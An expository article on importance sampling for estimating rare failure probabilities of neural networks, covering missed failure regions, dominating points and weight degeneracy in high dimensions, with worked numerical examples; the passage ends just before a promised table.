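# Missed failure regions and weight degeneracy in high-dimensional importance sampling

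## Estimating a rare failure probability by importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a small probability, or more generally an average, using random samples from a distribution other than the one of interest. The tester samples from a distribution under which the rare event happens often, then multiplies each result by a factor that corrects for the change of distribution. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) dates the method's first use to 1950, when physicists used it to estimate the probability that nuclear particles would penetrate a shield. Researchers now use it to estimate how often a neural network fails, for example how often a simulated car crashes or a language model gives a harmful answer. Even very rare failures can matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example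 of a model that answers a million queries a day. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the model gives one harmful answer a day on average.

The problem starts from a *nominal distribution*, written p, which gives the probability p(x) of each input or output x that could occur. The *failure set*, written A, holds every x that counts as a failure. The failure probability is the total nominal probability of that set:

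p(A) = Σ p(x), summed over all x in A,

with an integral in place of the sum when x is continuous. Let I(x) equal 1 when x is in A and 0 when it is not. Then p(A) is also the average of I(x) under p, and random samples can estimate an average.

### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

The obvious approach, *plain Monte Carlo*, draws n samples from the nominal distribution, counts the failures and divides by n. The result is right on average. Its variance is p(A)(1 − p(A))/n, so its standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate), as a fraction of the true probability, is

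√((1 − p(A)) / (n·p(A))), or about 1/√(n·p(A)) when p(A) is small.

The product n·p(A) is the expected number of failures in the sample. A standard error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred failures, however rare they are, which takes about 100/p(A) draws, or ten million for a failure probability of 0.00001. Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) give the same rule and apply it to a probability of 10⁻⁹, which needs about 10¹¹ draws. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states the rule as 10^(r+2) samples for a probability of 10^(−r). *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) puts the need at "billions of samples" for a probability near 10⁻⁹, which is roughly enough to see a few failures but well short of what a 10% standard error requires.

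Even with a relative standard error of 10%, about one estimate in three is more than 10% from the truth under the usual normal approximation. Reducing that to one in twenty takes nearly four times as many draws, or 38 million in the example. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) derive a sufficient sample size that does not rely on the normal approximation. For the same target, it is 200 million.

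With far fewer draws, the estimate is usually zero. If the failure probability is 0.00001, ten thousand draws have about a 90% chance of containing no failures. As Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a sample mean that is almost always zero cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

When the true probability p(A) is 0.00001, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only 0.00001, even though it misses the failure probability entirely. Researchers therefore divide the error by the true value. The *relative error* of an estimate is |estimate − p(A)| / p(A), so an estimate of zero has a relative error of 1, or 100%. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues for this measure because an estimate of a tiny quantity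 is meaningful only if its error is small relative to that quantity. However, that paper, Bai and colleagues and *Safe Start* (2026) all use "relative error" for a standard deviation divided by a mean, which describes the spread of an estimator rather than the error of any one estimate. "Relative standard error" is a safer name for the spread of the final estimate.

### Weighting samples from another distribution

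Importance sampling draws x₁, …, xₙ from a *proposal*, written q, that produces failures more often than p does. Each sample gets an *importance weight*, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). If the proposal produces some x fifty times as often as the nominal distribution would, each occurrence counts for a fiftieth. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)·I(xᵢ).

The *failure-restricted weight*, w(x)·I(x), is the importance weight if the sample x failed and zero otherwise. The method requires sampling from q, checking whether each sample failed, and computing the ratio p(x)/q(x).

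The proof that the estimate is unbiased takes one line. The expected contribution of a single draw is

Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · I(x) = Σ p(x)·I(x) = p(A).

The q in front, which is the chance of drawing x, cancels the q in the weight. This works only where q(x) is positive, because an x that the proposal never produces never enters the left-hand sum. The *support condition* is therefore that q(x) must be positive for every x in the failure set that has positive nominal probability. Outside the failure set, q may be zero because those terms contribute nothing. Many authors require more. Angell and colleagues require q to be positive wherever p is positive, a condition that Owen calls a "safe harbour" in his slides because it is sufficient whatever quantity one later averages.

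Unbiasedness is a statement about the average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. How far a single estimate strays depends on the variance, which for n draws is

(1/n) · [ Σ p(x)²/q(x) − p(A)² ], with the sum over x in A.

That sum also equals Σ p(x)·w(x). In plain Monte Carlo every weight is 1, so the sum equals p(A). Importance sampling does better when the weights on failures average less than 1 under p. A failure with an appreciable p(x) and a tiny q(x) has a large weight, and one such failure can dominate the sum.

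### An example with five inputs

Suppose a car's vision network meets one of five conditions, and it fails in fog and glare but not in the other three. The proposal gives each condition probability 0.2.

| Condition | Nominal p | Fails? | Proposal q | Weight p/q | Failure-restricted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.6 | no | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.3 | no | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Dusk | 0.0989 | no | 0.2 | 0.4945 | 0 |
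| Fog | 0.001 | yes | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Glare | 0.0001 | yes | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The true failure probability is 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. The expected value of one weighted draw is 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.0005, which is also 0.0011.

Suppose ten draws give clear twice, rain three times, dusk once, fog three times and glare once. The failure-restricted weights sum to 3 × 0.005 + 0.0005 = 0.0155, so the estimate is 0.0155 / 10 = 0.00155. Its relative error is a poor 41%, but ten plain Monte Carlo draws would give an estimate of zero about 99 times in 100. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 320 draws from this proposal, or about 91,000 with plain Monte Carlo.

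### The ideal proposal

The proposal draws fog and glare equally often although fog is ten times as probable, so a draw of fog adds ten times as much to the total as a draw of glare. The remaining variance comes from this difference and from the zeros that harmless conditions add. A proposal that never drew a harmless condition and drew fog ten times as often as glare would give an estimate with no variance. Fog would have probability 10/11 and glare 1/11, so the weights would be 0.001 ÷ (10/11) = 0.0011 for fog and 0.0001 ÷ (1/11) = 0.0011 for glare. A single draw of either would give the exact failure probability, 0.0011.

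The general form of this ideal proposal is

q*(x) = p(x)·I(x) / p(A),

which is the *failure distribution*, the nominal distribution conditioned on failure. LLorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, derive it from Jensen's inequality. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, and the two are equal only for a constant, so the variance vanishes exactly when the failure-restricted weight is the same for every draw.

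Nobody can use q* directly, because its formula has p(A) in the denominator, so computing a weight under q* requires the probability being estimated. Sampling from q* would also require knowing which inputs fail and in what proportions, which testers usually don't know for a neural network. A tester can, however, evaluate the numerator, p(x)·I(x), at any chosen x by computing p(x) and running the system once. The tester therefore treats q* as a target and looks for a proposal that is close to it and easy to sample from.

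The usual measure of closeness is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average log ratio of two distributions, taken under the first. For the failure distribution and a proposal it is

KL(q*‖q) = Σ q*(x) · ln( q*(x)/q(x) ).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if the proposal gives zero probability to something that the failure distribution can produce. It also depends on the order of the distributions. In the five-input example, the divergence of the failure distribution from the uniform proposal is 1.30 nats, while the reverse divergence is infinite because the uniform proposal produces clear days, which the failure distribution never does. Plain Monte Carlo uses the nominal distribution as its proposal. The log ratio is then ln(1/p(A)) for every failure, so the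 divergence is 6.81 nats in the example and 11.5 nats when the failure probability is 0.00001. Angell and colleagues look for the candidate proposal with the smallest KL(q*‖q), which they have to estimate because they cannot sample from q* either.

### The self-normalised estimator

Sometimes a tester knows p(x) only up to a constant factor. This is routine in Bayesian statistics, where the constant is often as hard to compute as the answer. The *self-normalised* estimator gets round the problem by dividing by the total of the weights instead of by n:

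Σ w(xᵢ)·I(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ).

An unknown constant factor in p or q cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In the ten draws above, the weights of all the samples, including those that did not fail, add up to 11.01, so the self-normalised estimate is 0.0155/11.01 = 0.00141. This estimate always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the ordinary estimate can exceed 1 if a failing sample has a large enough weight. However, it is biased, because the expected value of a ratio of two averages is generally not the ratio of their expected values. The bias normally shrinks toward zero as n grows.

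The self-normalised estimator also has a stricter support condition. Its denominator must converge to 1, so q must be positive wherever p is, whether or not the system fails there. A proposal that draws only fog and glare, with equal probability, violates this condition. The ordinary estimator still works, because its weights of 0.002 and 0.0002 average to the correct failure probability of 0.0011. The self-normalised estimator always returns 1, because every sample is a failure.

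For rare failures, the larger drawback of the self-normalised estimator is that its relative error has a minimum for a given number of draws, whatever the proposal. The best proposal is proportional to p(x)·|I(x) − p(A)|. This quantity totals p(A)(1 − p(A)) over the failure set and the same over all other inputs, so half the draws from the best proposal are inputs that do not fail. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, stresses that even this proposal cannot reduce the variance to zero and that better adaptation would not help. Llorente and Martino's formula for the minimum variance gives a relative standard error of about 2/√n for a failure probability. A 10% relative standard error therefore requires at least about 400 draws, more than the crude uniform proposal needed with the ordinary estimator. Where p and q are both fully known,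 as they often are in tests of neural networks, the ordinary estimator is the natural choice.

### What gets sampled in tests of neural networks

So far, x could be anything. In published work on neural networks, it is usually one of three kinds of object.

The input can be continuous, such as the pixel values of an image or noise added to them. The nominal distribution then has a density, and the weight is a ratio of densities. Bai and colleagues draw inputs from a Gaussian distribution and ask how often the network's output exceeds a threshold. One of their motivating cases is measuring robustness by randomly perturbing a correctly classified image within a small distance and estimating the probability that the network's label changes.

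In tests of vehicles and aircraft, x describes a simulated scenario. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the general set-up. A simulator runs the system in an environment, and disturbances act on that environment at each time step. A failure is any run that violates a stated safety property, for instance that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The nominal distribution is a probability model of the disturbances, which engineers build from expert judgement or fit to data. The survey separates estimating a failure probability from two related tasks, finding any failure and finding the most likely one. These tasks are easy to confuse in practice because all three involve searching for failures, but finding a single crash in simulation does not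 show how often crashes happen.

For language models, x is a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes, and either the prompt or the response can be random. Wu and Hilton randomise the prompt. They draw each token independently from a specified distribution, run the model deterministically, and ask how often it outputs one particular token next, with target probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and randomise the response, so the failure probability is the probability that a judge (here another model) marks a sampled response as harmful. The language model itself is then the nominal distribution. It gives each successive token a probability, and the product of these is p(x), which is already normalised. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats estimates over responses as complementary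 to its own line of work, which continues Wu and Hilton's. A low probability of one kind does not imply a low probability of the other, since a model that is safe on nearly all prompts may still be dangerous on one.

Whatever x is, the estimate depends on the chosen nominal distribution p as much as on the network, so it means little unless p is reported with it. If the car in the example moves to a coast where fog has probability 0.05 instead of 0.001, and clear days become correspondingly rarer, its failure probability rises from 0.0011 to 0.0501, about 46-fold, even though the network has not changed. Importance sampling corrects for the difference between q and p, but not for a change in p itself. Such shifts are not unusual. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query without adversarial intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and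 Wu and Hilton warn that inputs which are rare under a test distribution can become much more common once somebody is looking for them.

Even with the right nominal distribution, the samples may miss some of the regions where the system fails, and the estimate then leaves out the probability of those regions. A few samples may also carry nearly all the weight, which is called weight degeneracy. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) traces weight degeneracy to a proposal that gives too little probability to part of the failure set.

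## How a missed failure region lowers the estimate without warning

An unbiased estimator can be too low in almost every run. Suppose the proposal almost never draws from one of the failure regions. Nearly every run then leaves out that region's probability. The average over all possible runs is still correct, because on the very rare occasions when a draw does land there, its weight is large enough to make up for all the runs without one. In symbols,

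p(A) = P(miss) · E[estimate | miss] + P(visit) · E[estimate | visit],

where a run misses if none of its draws lands in the region. If P(visit) is one in a billion, a tester will in practice only see estimates from runs that miss. These average almost exactly p(A) minus the *missed mass*, the nominal probability of the region that no sample has reached.

### A failure set with two tails

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a theorem about a case simple enough to check by hand. The input x is a single number with the standard normal distribution, N(0,1). The system fails when x is at least γ or at most −kγ. A larger γ makes failure rarer, and the lower failure region starts k times as far from 0 as the upper one. The tester knows only about the upper region and shifts the mean of this distribution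 to γ, so the proposal is N(γ,1).

Take γ = 4 and k = 0.9, so that the system fails at 4 or above and at −3.6 or below. Write T(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The failure probability is

p(A) = T(4) + T(3.6) = 0.0000317 + 0.0001591 = 0.0001908.

The lower region starts closer to zero and holds 83% of the total. The importance weight is the ratio of the two normal densities, which simplifies to

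w(x) = e^(8 − 4x).

Half the draws from N(4,1) are at 4 or above, so a run of 10,000 has about 5,000 failures, each with a weight of at most e^(−8), or 0.000335. The resulting estimate is close to T(4), or 0.0000317. The expected square of the failure-restricted weight over the upper region is e^16 · T(8), which is 5.51 times the square of T(4). The relative standard deviation of one draw is therefore √4.51, or 2.12, and the relative standard error of 10,000 draws is 2.1%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0000304 to 0.0000330. The true failure probability is six times the estimate, about 236 standard errors above it.

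A draw from N(4,1) lands in the lower region only if it falls at least 7.6 standard deviations below its mean. The chance is T(7.6), about 1.5 in 10¹⁴, so about one in every 6.8 billion runs of 10,000 draws would contain such a draw. Its weight would be at least e^22.4, or 5.3 billion, and 10.7 billion on average. Even after division by 10,000, the draw would push the estimated probability above 500,000. The average increase, 1.07 million, times the chance that a run contains such a draw, 1.48 × 10⁻¹⁰, is 0.000159, the probability of the lower region. The estimator is therefore unbiased only because very rare runs give estimates far above 1, which are impossible as probabilities.

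With the lower region included, the true relative standard error of the estimate from 10,000 importance sampling draws is about 12.6 million percent. Reducing it to 10% would take 1.6 × 10¹⁶ draws, compared with 524,000 for plain Monte Carlo. Ten thousand plain Monte Carlo draws would give only a rough estimate, with a relative standard error of 72%, but about four in five such runs would include a failure from the lower region.

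### Why the standard error looks small

Let Z be the failure-restricted weight of one draw. Arief and colleagues prove, in the first part of a two-part theorem, that E[Z²]/E[Z]² grows exponentially with γ for any k between 0 and 3. This ratio is one more than the relative variance of a single draw, so the true relative variance becomes very large as failures get rarer.

The second part describes what a tester sees when the number of draws n grows only polynomially with γ. For any tolerance ε > 0,

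P( |estimate − T(γ)| > ε·T(γ) ) = O(γ/(nε²)),

which means that the chance is at most a constant times γ/(nε²). The estimate settles on T(γ), the probability of the upper region alone. The spread within the sample is misleading as well. With the same bound on the chance of an exception, and for ε below 1, the mean of the squared Z values divided by the square of their mean stays below

(1+ε)/(1−ε)² · e^(γ²)·T(2γ)/T(γ)².

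The last fraction is 5.51 in the example, and it grows only in proportion to γ.

The first part follows from two exact formulas:

E[Z] = T(γ) + T(kγ),

E[Z²] = e^(γ²) · [ T(2γ) + T((k−1)γ) ].

In the example, T((k−1)γ) is T(−0.4), or 0.655. Multiplying this by e^16 gives an E[Z²] of about 5.8 million, while E[Z]² is 3.6 × 10⁻⁸. Nearly all of the variance comes from the lower region. The limit is k < 3 because a region more than three times as far out is so improbable that even its huge weights do not make the ratio grow exponentially.

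The proof of the second part depends on whether any draw lands at −kγ or below. The chance that one does is at most n·T((k+1)γ), which tends to zero because T((k+1)γ) shrinks exponentially while n grows only polynomially. If none does, every weight is the same as in a simpler problem where the system fails only at γ or above. The proposal N(γ,1) suits that problem well, so Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation by the variance, shows that the estimate is likely to be near T(γ). Applying the inequality to the squared weights shows that the sample's spread is also likely to be small.

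It also follows from the proof that no further calculation on the same sample can help. In all but one run in 6.8 billion, the draws, failures and weights are the same as in the problem with no lower region, and so is every diagnostic computed from them, including the effective sample size. The error can also grow greatly with little change in the standard error. With k still at 0.9, the estimate is too low by a factor of 6 at γ = 4, 35 at γ = 6 and about 480 at γ = 8, while the tester's standard error from 10,000 draws rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

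### Dominating points

If the tester knows where the system fails, a standard way to prevent this is to place part of the proposal at each of the failure set's *dominating points*, which are roughly the most probable failures in each direction. Bai and colleagues define them for a Gaussian nominal distribution with any mean and covariance. The definition is simplest for a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, where the points closest to the origin are the most probable.

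For a point a, draw the plane through a at right angles to the line from the origin to a. The half-space of a is everything on the far side of that plane, that is, every x with a·x ≥ |a|². A collection of failure points is a set of dominating points if three conditions hold:

- Every failure lies in the half-space of at least one of the points.
- Each point is the closest to the origin of all the failures in its own half-space.
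- Removing any point would leave some failures uncovered.

A convex failure set that excludes the origin has a single dominating point. The example has two, 4 and −3.6.

The half-spaces matter because they limit the weights. If the proposal is the nominal distribution moved to a, the weight is

w(x) = e^(|a|²/2 − a·x).

Inside the half-space, a·x is at least |a|², so the weight is at most e^(−|a|²/2). Outside it, the weight has no upper bound and grows exponentially as x moves in the direction of −a.

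A mixture proposal can draw from N(aᵢ, I) with probability αᵢ for each dominating point aᵢ. Its density is at least αᵢ times that of component i, so a failure in the half-space of aᵢ has a weight of at most e^(−|aᵢ|²/2)/αᵢ. Every failure lies in one of the half-spaces, so none can have an enormous weight. If the tester leaves out a component, this bound no longer applies to the failures that only its half-space covered. Bai and colleagues prove that if the mixture includes every dominating point and the network's output is a piecewise linear function of its input, E[Z²]/E[Z]² grows at most polynomially as the failure threshold rises.

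In the two-tail example, sampling from an equal mixture of N(4,1) and N(−3.6,1) gives every failure a weight of at most 0.0031. The table compares this mixture with the other two proposals.

| Proposal, 10,000 draws | Usual estimate (truth 0.000191) | Relative standard error computed from the run | True relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), plain Monte Carlo | 0 to 0.0004 | 50% or more | 72% |
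| N(4,1) | 0.0000317 | 2.1% | 12.6 million % |
| Equal mixture of N(4,1) and N(−3.6,1) | 0.000191 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The correct mixture has a slightly larger computed standard error than the proposal that misses most of the failure probability, so a tester who picked the one with the smaller standard error would pick the wrong one.

Finding all the dominating points is the hard part. Bai and colleagues find the failure closest to the mean, exclude its half-space, and repeat until no failures remain. Each step is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it requires access to the network's weights. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, the search took a week to find the first 100 points for a small digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons, and there may have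 been many more. For a black-box simulator, the tester cannot write down the optimisation problem, so Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound, which requires an assumption about the shape of the failure set.

### When an omitted point does little harm

Researchers knew the danger of omitting a point long before these methods were applied to neural networks. Large deviations theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink, identifies the most likely way for an event to happen, and a common recipe was to centre the proposal there. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples in which this recipe provably fails. In some, the variance falls more slowly than plain Monte Carlo's as the event becomes rarer. In others, it rises or is infinite. In all of them, the event can happen in more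 than one way, and Glasserman and Wang's alternative estimators give explicit weight to the less likely ways.

One of their examples concerns the average of m independent terms. Each term is a normal variable with mean 1.5 and variance 1, minus an exponential variable with mean 1. The event is that the average is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. The upper-tail probability shrinks roughly as e^(−0.29m) and the lower-tail probability as e^(−0.70m). If the proposal targets only the upper tail, the variance of the estimator grows without limit as m increases, even though the probability of the event goes to zero.

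*Over-Conservativeness* reran this example with 10,000 draws and m between 10 and 100. The faulty estimator and one that covers both tails gave very similar estimates and confidence intervals, because the lower tail's probability is only about e^(−0.41m) times the upper tail's. Ignoring factors that change more slowly, that ratio is 1.6% at m = 10, and it is negligible at m = 100. The faulty estimator's huge variance comes from draws that no run of realistic length contains, and a run without them misses only the small probability of the lower tail.

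Apart from ordinary sampling noise, the relative error of a run that misses a failure region is that region's share of the failure probability. In the two-tail example, moving the lower region from −3.6 to −6 while keeping the proposal N(4,1) raises the true relative variance of one draw slightly, from 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 2.0 × 10¹⁴, but the usual estimate goes from 83% too low to only 0.003% too low. Even a tester who knew the true variance could not use it to tell these two cases apart.

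*Over-Conservativeness* therefore proposes *probabilistic efficiency* as a different criterion. It requires the estimate to be within a given fraction of the truth with high probability, using a number of draws that grows more slowly than exponentially. The paper proves that a proposal meets this criterion when it is aimed only at the most significant dominating points, which for a standard normal distribution are those closest to the origin. In a test on a random walk with ten dominating points, the estimate was 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ with a proposal using one point and 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with one using all ten. On the digit classifier, using anywhere from 1 to 41 points made no noticeable difference to the estimates. The estimates also agreed with those from ten million plain Monte Carlo draws wherever failures were common enough for plain Monte Carlo to work. Adding points tended to widen the confidence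 intervals.

This guarantee assumes that the tester has found the closest failure, so it does not apply to the original two-tail example, where the omitted point, −3.6, is the closest. An exact search such as that of Bai and colleagues returns that failure first, but a heuristic search may stop at a different one.

The result also describes what happens as failures become ever rarer. At a fixed level of rarity, many slightly more distant regions can together be more probable than the closest one. For example, a system in a space of more than a hundred dimensions might fail beyond a plane at distance 4 from the origin and also beyond each of a hundred planes at distance 4.5, all at right angles to one another. The hundred regions have a total probability of about 0.00034, more than ten times that of the closest one. *Over-Conservativeness* itself recommends the older, variance-based criteria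 as safer wherever a tester can find all the points.

### Too few draws for the proposal

A proposal can also miss the most important part of a single connected failure region. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyse what an estimator returns before it has enough draws to converge. Their basic case is again an average of m independent terms, each with mean zero, and the event is that the average is at least a. The proposal *tilts* each term, multiplying its density by e^(θx) and rescaling. For standard normal terms, this moves the mean from 0 to θ, and the best choice is θ = a.

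Let the number of draws be n = e^(rm), so that r measures the sample size on an exponential scale. With normal terms, the proposal produces an average near x with probability of about e^(−m(x−θ)²/2). A sample of e^(rm) draws therefore contains such averages only if (x−θ)²/2 is less than r. Let Aᵣ be the part of the failure set where this holds. Choi and Glynn prove that the estimate approaches the probability of Aᵣ instead of the probability of A, in the sense that the two have the same exponent:

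(1/m) · ln(estimate) → −min x²/2, with the minimum over x in Aᵣ.

If Aᵣ is empty, the estimate is zero.

When the tilt is too small, with θ between 0 and a, the first failures to appear are those nearest a, which are also the most probable. The estimate is zero until these failures appear, when r reaches (a−θ)²/2, and has the right exponent from then on. When the tilt is too large, failures appear at once but are too extreme, so the estimate is close to the probability that the average exceeds θ − √(2r). It rises as the sample grows and is correct once r reaches (θ−a)²/2. On this exponential scale, a larger sample can only raise the estimate, so any error from having too few draws is an underestimate.

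The effect is large even with a single normal input. Suppose the system fails only at 4 or above, so that the truth is 0.0000317, and the tester makes 10,000 draws:

- With no tilt, which is plain Monte Carlo, about 73% of runs give zero.
- With the mean moved to 4, the relative standard error is 2.1%.
- With the mean moved to 10, practically every draw is a failure, yet the usual estimate is around 10⁻⁹, some 30,000 times too low.

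The failures that matter most are just above 4, six standard deviations below the mean of the last proposal, so a high failure rate among the draws is not evidence of a good proposal. In this case, however, the problem is visible in the weights, because a single draw usually carries more than half of the total weight.

Choi and Glynn put the number of draws required at about the exponential of the KL divergence of the failure distribution from the proposal, and Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove the same rule in a fairly general setting. The divergence depends on the whole shape of the proposal, so centering it on the failure region may not be enough. In one experiment, Choi and Glynn estimate the probability that m exponential variables, each with mean 1, average above 1.3. They compare two proposals with mean 1.3 for each variable,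 one exponential and one normal with variance 1. At the same sample size, the exponential proposal should give roughly the right exponent, while the normal one gives far smaller estimates. The divergence of an exponential distribution with mean 1.3 from that normal distribution is 0.50 nats per variable, so the normal proposal needs about e^(0.50m) draws, but the experiment used 100·e^(0.036m).

They also apply the theory to an event with two tails, in which the average of m standard normal terms is above 1 or below −1.2. The proposal has mean 1. By their formula, the relative error shrinks until the sample reaches about e^(0.44m) draws. It then stays near e^(−0.22m), the neglected lower tail's share of the probability, until the sample reaches about e^(2.42m) draws and begins to include that tail. Plain Monte Carlo becomes more accurate than importance sampling at about e^(0.94m) draws because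 it reaches the lower tail much sooner. A tester anywhere on this plateau could double the sample, see no change in the estimate and wrongly conclude that it had converged.

### No support, negligible density and undersampling

An estimate can miss a region's probability for three reasons, which require different checks. The proposal may be unable to generate points in the region, it may generate them too rarely for any to appear in the sample, or the draws that land in the region may fall in the wrong part of it.

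If the proposal N(4,1) in the original two-tail example is truncated so that it never produces a value at or below −3.6, the support condition fails and the estimator is biased. Its expected value is 0.0000317, regardless of the number of draws. A tester can often find this fault by reading the proposal's definition, without running the system.

Without the cut, the proposal has positive density everywhere, so the estimator is unbiased, but the density in the lower region is negligible. The two proposals give different results in only one run in 6.8 billion. Satisfying the support condition therefore gives the tester almost no practical protection.

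*On the Optimal Importance Process for Piecewise Deterministic Markov Process* (Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in simulations of power-generation systems and calls it *over-biasing*. The proposal produces one type of failure so often that another type never appears in the sample, so the tester underestimates both the failure probability and the variance. Chraibi and colleagues prefer to use their method only on systems simple enough that engineers can identify the types of failure, which testers can seldom do for a neural network.

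In the third case, the sample includes failures from the neglected region, which makes the fault easy to overlook. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normals, and the system fails if x₁ is at least 4 or x₂ is at least 3.6. The failure probability is again 0.000191. The tester moves the mean of x₁ to 4 and leaves the distribution of x₂ unchanged. On average, a run of 10,000 draws contains 1.6 failures with x₂ above 3.6, and about four runs in five contain at least one.

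The weight, however, is still e^(8 − 4x₁), and the proposal now draws x₁ from around 4. A typical failure in the second region therefore has a weight of 0.000335 and raises the estimate by about 0.1%. Under the nominal distribution, 84% of failures in that region have x₁ below 1, but only one draw in 740 from the proposal does. About 19 runs in 20 give an estimate less than half the true failure probability. Roughly one run in 470 includes a failure with x₂ above 3.6 and x₁ below 1. That failure has a weight of at least 55, which raises the estimate to 0.0055 or more, nearly 30 times the true value.

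Chraibi and colleagues point out that weight degeneracy typically appears only if a few draws land in the neglected region. In most runs none do, so the weights look normal. On average the proposal needs 4.7 million draws to produce one failure with x₂ above 3.6 and x₁ below 1, while plain Monte Carlo needs about 7,500.

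## How many samples high dimension requires

A proposal can reach every failure region and still give a useless estimate if it differs slightly from the failure distribution in each of many coordinates. When the coordinates are independent, the importance weight of an input is a product with one ratio per coordinate, so small differences multiply. The logarithm of the weight is a sum,

ln w(x) = Σ ln( pⱼ(xⱼ)/qⱼ(xⱼ) ), with one term for each of the d coordinates,

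and the variances of independent terms add up. If each term has variance v, the log-weight has a standard deviation of √(v·d). A draw one standard deviation above the mean then has e^(2√(v·d)) times the weight of a draw one standard deviation below it. With enough coordinates, a few draws carry nearly all the weight. The log-weight of a language model's response is also a sum, with one term per token.

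### A small shift in every coordinate

In the example of the car that fails in fog and glare, the ideal proposal gave every draw a failure-restricted weight of 0.0011, the exact failure probability. Suppose the simulator also draws d values of camera noise, each independently from N(0,1), and the noise never affects whether the car fails. A tester keeps the ideal proposal for the driving conditions but moves the mean of every noise value to 0.1. Each draw now has the weight 0.0011·w(x), where

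w(x) = e^(0.005d − 0.1·Σxⱼ).

Under this proposal, the sum Σxⱼ has mean 0.1d and variance d, so ln w is normal with mean −0.005d and variance 0.01d. If Y is normal with mean m and variance s², the average of e^Y is e^(m + s²/2). The average of w is therefore e⁰ = 1, which keeps the estimate unbiased, but the average of w² is e^(0.01d).

The *effective sample size* (ESS) summarises how unevenly the weights fall. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, so it equals n when all n weights are the same and 1 when a single draw carries everything. Dividing it by n gives the squared average weight over the average squared weight. As n grows, therefore,

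ESS/n → e^(−0.01d).

The shift in each coordinate is only a tenth of a standard deviation, but the limit falls from 0.37 with 100 noise values to 0.0004 with 784, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image. With 3,072 values, enough for a 32 × 32 colour image, it is about 5 in 10¹⁴.

The relative standard error of the estimate is √((e^(0.01d) − 1)/n). At d = 784, it is 50% with 10,000 draws, and reducing it to 10% takes about 254,000 draws. Plain Monte Carlo reaches 10% with only 91,000 draws for the same failure probability, so the harm from shifting the irrelevant noise outweighs the benefit of a perfect proposal for the driving conditions. At d = 3,072, a 10% relative standard error takes 2.2 × 10¹⁵ draws.

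At d = 3,072, no real run has an ESS near the limiting value, because the ESS of a sample cannot be less than 1. In a run of 10,000 draws, the largest weight makes up about half of the total on average, and the estimate is typically around 0.00008, or 7% of the true value. The average of w equals 1 only because of draws with weights in the millions, and a run of this length almost never contains one. The result is an underestimate, as with a missed failure region, but here the problem can be detected from the uneven weights.

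Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, proved that this collapse is general. They studied *particle filters*, which track a changing system such as the weather by drawing possible states from a forecast and weighting each by how well it fits new observations. The forecast is the proposal, and the target is the distribution of the state given the observations. When the dimension d is large, the log-weight is close to normal with a standard deviation proportional to √d, and the largest weight's share of the total tends to 1 unless the sample size n grows fast enough. For Gaussian forecasts and observation errors, this collapse occurs whenever ln n grows more slowly than d, so n must grow exponentially with d to prevent it. Under weaker assumptions, they proved collapse only when ln n grows more slowly than the cube root of d.

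In simulations with 400 repetitions of each setting, the sample size grew with the dimension d as d^2.5, from 316 draws in 10 dimensions to 100,000 in 100 dimensions. The largest weight still moved towards 1. Replacing the Gaussian observation errors with heavy-tailed Cauchy errors slowed this but did not prevent it.

### Proposals that are too wide or too narrow

An error in the spread of the proposal does more damage than the small shift. Suppose the tester leaves the mean of each noise value at 0 but uses a standard deviation σ instead of 1. The average squared weight per coordinate is

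∫ p(x)²/q(x) dx = σ² / √(2σ² − 1).

For a proposal 10% too wide (σ = 1.1), this equals 1.0154. Raised to the power 784, it is about 161,000, so ESS/n tends to 6 in a million.

This happens because nominal and proposal draws lie at different distances from the origin. In 784 dimensions, nearly all nominal draws have a distance close to √784 = 28, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, while draws from the wider proposal have distances close to 30.8. About half of nominal draws are closer than 28, but only about one proposal draw in 7,000 is, so those few draws have to represent half of the nominal distribution.

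The table gives the limit of ESS/n for the three errors.

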